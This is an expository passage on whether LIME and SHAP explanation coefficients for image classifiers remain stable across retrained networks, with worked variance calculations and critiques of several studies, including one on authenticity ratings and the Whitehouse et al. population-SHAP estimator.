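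## Do the coefficients survive retraining on different data?

A coefficient and its confidence interval come from a single network. Once the segmentation and replacement are stated, they can support the claim that this network used a region of a photograph, but not that networks trained for the same task use that region. *But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar distinction between auditing a model and using its explanations for scientific inquiry. A hospital that checks an X-ray classifier before installing it is auditing. A researcher who wants to know which signs in an X-ray reveal a disease also needs to know whether a network trained on other patients would give similar coefficients.

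### Variance between networks and within them

Suppose a laboratory collects five sets of training photographs, trains a network on each, and explains the toy photograph with the same superpixels and replacement every time. The output of each network is

0.10 + aA + (0.30 − a)B + 0.60ABC

with a different value of a. All five networks give the full photograph a probability of 1.00. LIME's target value for A, with equal weights, is a + 0.15.

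| Network | a | A's target value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The target values have a mean of 0.35 and a variance of 0.00625. If the laboratory trains another network and runs LIME on it once, the variance of A's coefficient is

total variance = variance of target values between networks + mean mask-sampling variance within a network

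The misfit is the same in all five networks, so the second part is 0.09/n, as for the original toy classifier.

| Masks | Between networks | Within a network | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00625 | 0.0009 | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.00625 | 0.00009 | 0.080 |
| 10,000 | 0.00625 | 0.000009 | 0.079 |

Using more masks cannot reduce the total standard deviation below 0.079. With 1,000 masks, the interval for one network extends only 0.019 to either side, but the interval for the mean over all such networks extends about 0.10. The 95 per cent prediction range for a sixth network's coefficient is 0.11 to 0.59. The interval for the mean and the prediction range both assume normally distributed target values, and they use a multiplier of 2.78 instead of 1.96 because five networks give only a rough estimate of the variance.

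Increasing the number of networks from five to fifty narrows the interval for the mean from ±0.10 to about ±0.02, even if the number of masks per network falls from 1,000 to 100. The number of classifier runs stays the same, but 45 more networks have to be trained.

With real networks, the laboratory would have only estimated coefficients, whose variance includes the mask-sampling error. Subtracting the average squared standard error gives an estimate of the variance between networks. For example, if five networks' estimates, each based on 100 masks, had a variance of 0.0072 and an average squared standard error of 0.0009, the estimated variance between networks would be 0.0072 − 0.0009 = 0.0063.

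### Ways of retraining

Few laboratories can collect five training sets. Retraining on the same photographs with a new random seed is easier, but it leaves out the variation due to the photographs. Bootstrapping the training set and training a new network on each resample includes this variation approximately. But as with masks, each resample leaves out more than a third of the original photographs, so the networks may vary more than they would with new, full-sized training sets.

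Dropout sampling takes even less compute. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training, and leaving it on afterwards produces many variants of one trained network. These variants all share the same weights, so they may not include solutions that a separate training run would find.

Even a good estimate of the variation between networks does not give a valid interval for the relationship in the world. Marx and colleagues fitted 100 linear models to synthetic data in which two of the three features had a correlation of 0.99, and estimated how much each feature's SHAP-based importance varied between models. The resulting 95 per cent intervals contained the true value only 51 per cent of the time. The models probably produced similar but wrong importances because they used a ridge penalty, which tends to divide an effect between two nearly identical features. Something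 similar could happen with an image classifier if nearly every dog in the training photographs wore a leash.

Marx and colleagues' Bayesian intervals reached 95 per cent coverage on the same data but were almost four times as wide. The intervals also depend on a prior distribution over models, and their coverage fell to 75 per cent when the prior had the wrong mean.

### Equally accurate networks with different explanations

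The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" in 2001 for cases in which several models fit the same data equally well but describe it differently. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, looked for this effect in the SHAP values of image classifiers. They kept the architecture and training images the same and varied the random seed, the order of the images or the dropout rate. To compare two networks, they trained a logistic regression to tell from a set of SHAP values which network it came from. Their measure of consistency is

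consistency = 1 − average of 2 × |accuracy of the logistic regression − 0.5|

It is 1 if the regression predicts no better than chance and 0 if its predictions are always right. The table shows some of their results for MNIST digits and for chest X-rays with and without signs of fluid in the lungs.

| Classifier | Images | Accuracy | SHAP consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | Digits | 94.1% | 0.94 |
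| Network with two convolutional layers | Digits | 99.0% | 0.07 |
| ResNet18 | Digits | 99.4% | 0 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | Digits | 99.1% | 0.22 |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | 75.7% | 0.33 |
| Ensemble of three DenseNets | X-rays | 80.8% | 0.34 |

These results show that the SHAP values differed systematically between networks of similar accuracy, but they don't show how large the differences were. If one network gave a pixel a coefficient of 0.400 in every image and another gave it 0.401, the regression could separate the networks perfectly and the consistency would be 0. The measure can also miss large disagreements. If two networks highlighted different parts of each image but had the same overall distribution of SHAP values, the regression could do no better than chance and the consistency would be 1.

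The support vector machine's high score is not very surprising, because its training has a single best solution that should hardly depend on the seed or the order of the images. It might still give quite different SHAP values if trained on other images, which Watson and colleagues did not test.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the initial weights, only the order of the data, only the dropout, or all three. For images, they used ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. They compared explanations only where two networks predicted the same class, so different predictions could not account for differences between the explanations. Networks with similar accuracy could still rely on different parts of the input. On tabular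 data, changing the initial weights generally caused the most disagreement about the top features, but on images the sources of randomness had more similar effects.

Apicella and colleagues did not use LIME or SHAP. One of their four methods, occlusion, is related because it also hides parts of the image, while the other three trace the output back through the network. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) found that LIME explanations similarly depend on the training seed, but it tested text classifiers.

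Disagreement can also come from the choice of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that SHAP values disagree across different kinds of models even when the models make the same predictions. Retraining one architecture many times would not reveal this variation.

### Networks that judge whether images look real

The most detailed LIME results for retrained image networks come from *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*. The researchers used six pretrained networks and 1,367 AI-generated images, which 25 people had rated for authenticity. They froze each network and trained only a small new section at the end to predict ratings from the network's features. They trained this section ten times per network, each time with new initial weights and a new random split of the images into training, validation and test sets. Each training set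 had about 960 images.

They then pruned each network, removing channels from its last convolutional layer if this improved predictions for the test images. For LIME, they divided each image into at most 150 superpixels and used 1,200 masks, keeping each superpixel with a probability of 0.7 and replacing hidden ones with the image's mean colour. The table shows how closely the heatmaps from the ten versions of each network agreed. The overlap is the Jaccard index between the top 5 per cent of areas in two heatmaps.

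| Network | Correlation | Overlap, top 5% | R² of the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| ResNet152 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| VGG16 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| VGG19 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.44 |

An overlap of 0.39 means that two heatmaps share about 56 per cent of their top areas. Mask-sampling error could account for much of the disagreement. With 150 superpixels and an R² of 0.44, correcting R² for the number of coefficients gives 0.36. If each run uses new masks, the expected correlation between two LIME runs on the same network is then roughly

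0.36 / (0.36 + 0.64 × 150/1,049) = 0.80

With 100 superpixels it would be about 0.87. This calculation ignores the weights and the penalty and assumes the coefficients average about zero, but it shows the correlations in the table are close to what one might expect without any retraining. Running LIME twice on each network would have separated the variance due to LIME's sampling from the variance due to retraining.

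These results are limited evidence about retraining because the frozen layers gave all ten versions of a network the same features. The versions differed only in how they combined those features, and networks trained from scratch could vary more.

Heatmaps from different architectures agreed much less. The researchers averaged the ten heatmaps for each architecture before comparing them, which removes most of the random error. Even for EfficientNetB3, two such averages should have a correlation of about 0.97. LIME heatmaps from different architectures generally had low correlations, the highest being between the two VGG networks. Masking small squares of pixels gave correlations near zero, except between the VGG networks. Grad-CAM, which builds a heatmap from the last convolutional layer, gave low to moderate correlations.

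The networks also differed in what they had learned. Their predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.50 to 0.63, and the researchers estimated that even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82 because the ratings were not perfectly reliable. Images that people found authentic tended to look technically good. After the researchers removed the part of the ratings related to image quality, the VGG networks' predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity, while the other four networks kept correlations of 0.15 to 0.24. Someone who explained only a VGG network might mistake signs of image quality for signs of authenticity.

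### Explaining an ensemble

One way to reduce such disagreement is to average the outputs of several networks and explain the average. Because SHAP values are additive, the SHAP values of the averaged output are the averages of the individual networks' SHAP values, if all the networks use the same replacements. The same is true of LIME's target values. With ensembles of five toy networks, the variance between ensembles would be 0.00625/5, so the standard deviation would fall from 0.079 to 0.035.

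In Watson and colleagues' X-ray experiment, a voting ensemble of three networks was barely more consistent than a single network. But their measure is a poor test of the ensemble's benefit, because it can stay low even when the differences become much smaller.

In the authenticity study, an ensemble of all 60 networks predicted the ratings better than any single architecture, with a correlation of 0.73. LIME's surrogate had an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7 for the ensemble, but LIME's heatmaps correlated at only 0.5 to 0.6 with those from masking squares of pixels. The researchers concluded that LIME was not a workable substitute for pixel masking here. Part of the difference is expected, though, because LIME hides many superpixels at once, while pixel masking hides one square at a time.

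### When training images are few

More training images should generally make explanations more stable, because the networks are less likely to fit accidental patterns. Apicella and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Poiret and colleagues that found this tendency. But if two features always appear together, more photographs of the same kind will not determine which one a network uses.

Marx and colleagues estimated how training-set size affects SHAP explanations of MNIST digits. They drew a random network from a prior distribution, used it to relabel the training images, and trained a second network on those labels. The first network's SHAP values are known, so the difference between them and the second network's values measures the error from training. They repeated this many times to get a margin of error for the real network's SHAP values. The margin shrank as the number of training images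 rose from 10 to 1,000, and was negligible with 10,000.

These figures depend on the prior, and choosing a prior for a neural network is difficult. One version centred it on a network that had been partly trained on other MNIST images. MNIST digits are also small, centred and very similar to one another, so 10,000 photographs or X-rays may not be enough to give the same stability.

The evidence from medical images is weaker. In *Hallucinating Health*, Sharma, Kafle and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays, using training sets of 1,000, 500, 200, 100 and 50 images. They measured faithfulness by hiding each explanation's highest-ranked pixels and recording how far the network's confidence fell. They conclude that explanations become much less faithful when training images are scarce.

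Their results do not support this. Grad-CAM's faithfulness score was 0.006 with 50 training images, 0.027 with 100 and 0.0003 with 1,000, so it was lowest with the largest training set. Gradient SHAP's scores were slightly negative at every size. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a network with a confidence of 0.9999 may hardly react when some pixels are removed, which pushes the score towards zero however good the explanation is. They attribute the high score at 100 images to randomness in training, but only repeated training at each size could confirm that. Some of their LIME results come from a single image.

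The study shows that confidence is a poor warning sign of unstable coefficients. Average confidence was 0.992 with 50 training images and stayed above 0.99 at every other training-set size. Accuracy is not a reliable warning either, since Watson and colleagues' digit networks had different SHAP values despite accuracies of around 99 per cent. In the authenticity study, images with less consistent Grad-CAM heatmaps did not have significantly larger prediction errors. Training several networks and comparing their coefficients for the same photographs tests stability directly.

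### Averages over a population

Researchers often summarize how much a feature matters across a population by its mean absolute SHAP value, which prevents positive and negative effects from canceling. For a single trained network with exact SHAP values, this is an ordinary average over N randomly chosen records, with the usual standard error.

Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, address a harder problem. They want the SHAP values of the true relationship between the features and the outcome, which a trained model only approximates. If φ(X) is a feature's true SHAP value for a random record X, their target is

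θ = mean of |φ(X)|^p

With p = 1 this is the mean absolute SHAP value, and with p = 2 the mean squared one.

Using estimated SHAP values in this formula causes a bias that adding more records does not remove. Suppose a feature is irrelevant, so its true SHAP value is always zero, but the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. Positive and negative errors would cancel in an ordinary average, but their absolute values average 0.04. With more records, the confidence interval would narrow around 0.04 instead of zero unless the SHAP estimates became more accurate.

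The remedy is to add correction terms. Whitehouse and colleagues take two independent records, one with features X and the other with features X′ and outcome Y′, and calculate

|φ̂(X)|^p + γ(X) × [ψ(X, X′) − φ̂(X)] + α(X′) × [Y′ − μ̂(X′)]

Here φ̂ is the estimated SHAP value, μ̂ is the model's prediction of the outcome, and ψ is the SHAP value calculated from that model with X′ as the only background record. The second term uses γ, the slope of |φ|^p, to correct for errors in φ̂. The third term uses the model's prediction errors to correct for errors in μ̂, with a weight α that depends on how the features are distributed. The final estimate averages this expression over all pairs of records, with each record in both roles.

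To see how the correction works, suppose p = 2, the true SHAP value is 0.40 and the estimate is 0.45. The true square is 0.16, but the estimated square is 0.2025, an error of 0.0425. The slope is 2 × 0.45 = 0.90, and if the model is correct, ψ averages 0.40. The corrected value is 0.2025 + 0.90 × (0.40 − 0.45) = 0.1575. Its error is −0.0025, which is minus the square of the 0.05 error in the SHAP estimate. Because only squared errors remain, the error in φ̂ only needs to shrink faster than N^(−1/4). Without the correction, it would have to shrink faster than 1/√N, which is generally impossible.

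This argument requires a smooth function, and the absolute value has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1. Many records may lie exactly at this corner, because a feature can be irrelevant for part of the population. For p = 1, Whitehouse and colleagues therefore replace |φ| with

|φ| × tanh(β|φ|)

where tanh is a smooth function that rises from 0 towards 1. With β = 20, a SHAP value of 0.40 stays at 0.40, one of 0.05 becomes 0.038 and zero stays at zero. As the number of records grows, β must increase fast enough to remove the bias from smoothing, but more slowly than √N, or the corner causes trouble again. They prove that the estimate then approaches a normal distribution around the true mean absolute SHAP value, provided that the SHAP values are not too concentrated just above and below zero.

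If a feature is irrelevant for every record, the variance in their formula is zero and the normal approximation fails. They suggest setting a minimum variance, which keeps the interval valid but can make it too wide.

The experiment used simulated data with five features and measured the error of the estimated SHAP values, not the coverage of the confidence intervals. A corrected method for learning the SHAP values was consistently more accurate than an uncorrected one. The evidence therefore does not yet fully support the theory, especially for small samples.

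### Why images are harder to average

The average of a superpixel's coefficients across photographs has no clear meaning, because superpixel 12 may be an ear in one photograph and a patch of grass in the next. In a table of patients, by contrast, "age" means the same thing in every row. A fixed grid gives every photograph the same regions, but the average then describes a position, such as the top left corner, rather than an object such as an ear.

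The method of Whitehouse and colleagues has another problem with photographs. It combines some features of one record with the remaining features of another, and assumes that such combinations could occur in the population. Half of one dog photograph joined to half of another would not occur in a population of real photographs.

It is more practical to calculate one number per photograph that has the same meaning in all of them. For example, people could outline the muzzle in each dog photograph, and a program could calculate the share of the total absolute coefficients inside the outline. The result applies only to photographs where the muzzle is visible, and it still depends on the segmentation and replacement.

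Suppose this share averages 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between photographs, and that the average varies between retrained networks with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 400 photographs and one network, the standard error due to the choice of photographs is 0.20/√400 = 0.01. For a claim about networks of this kind, the total standard error is √(0.01² + 0.05²) = 0.051, and a million photographs would only reduce it to 0.050. Using five networks on the same 400 photographs would reduce it to 0.024.
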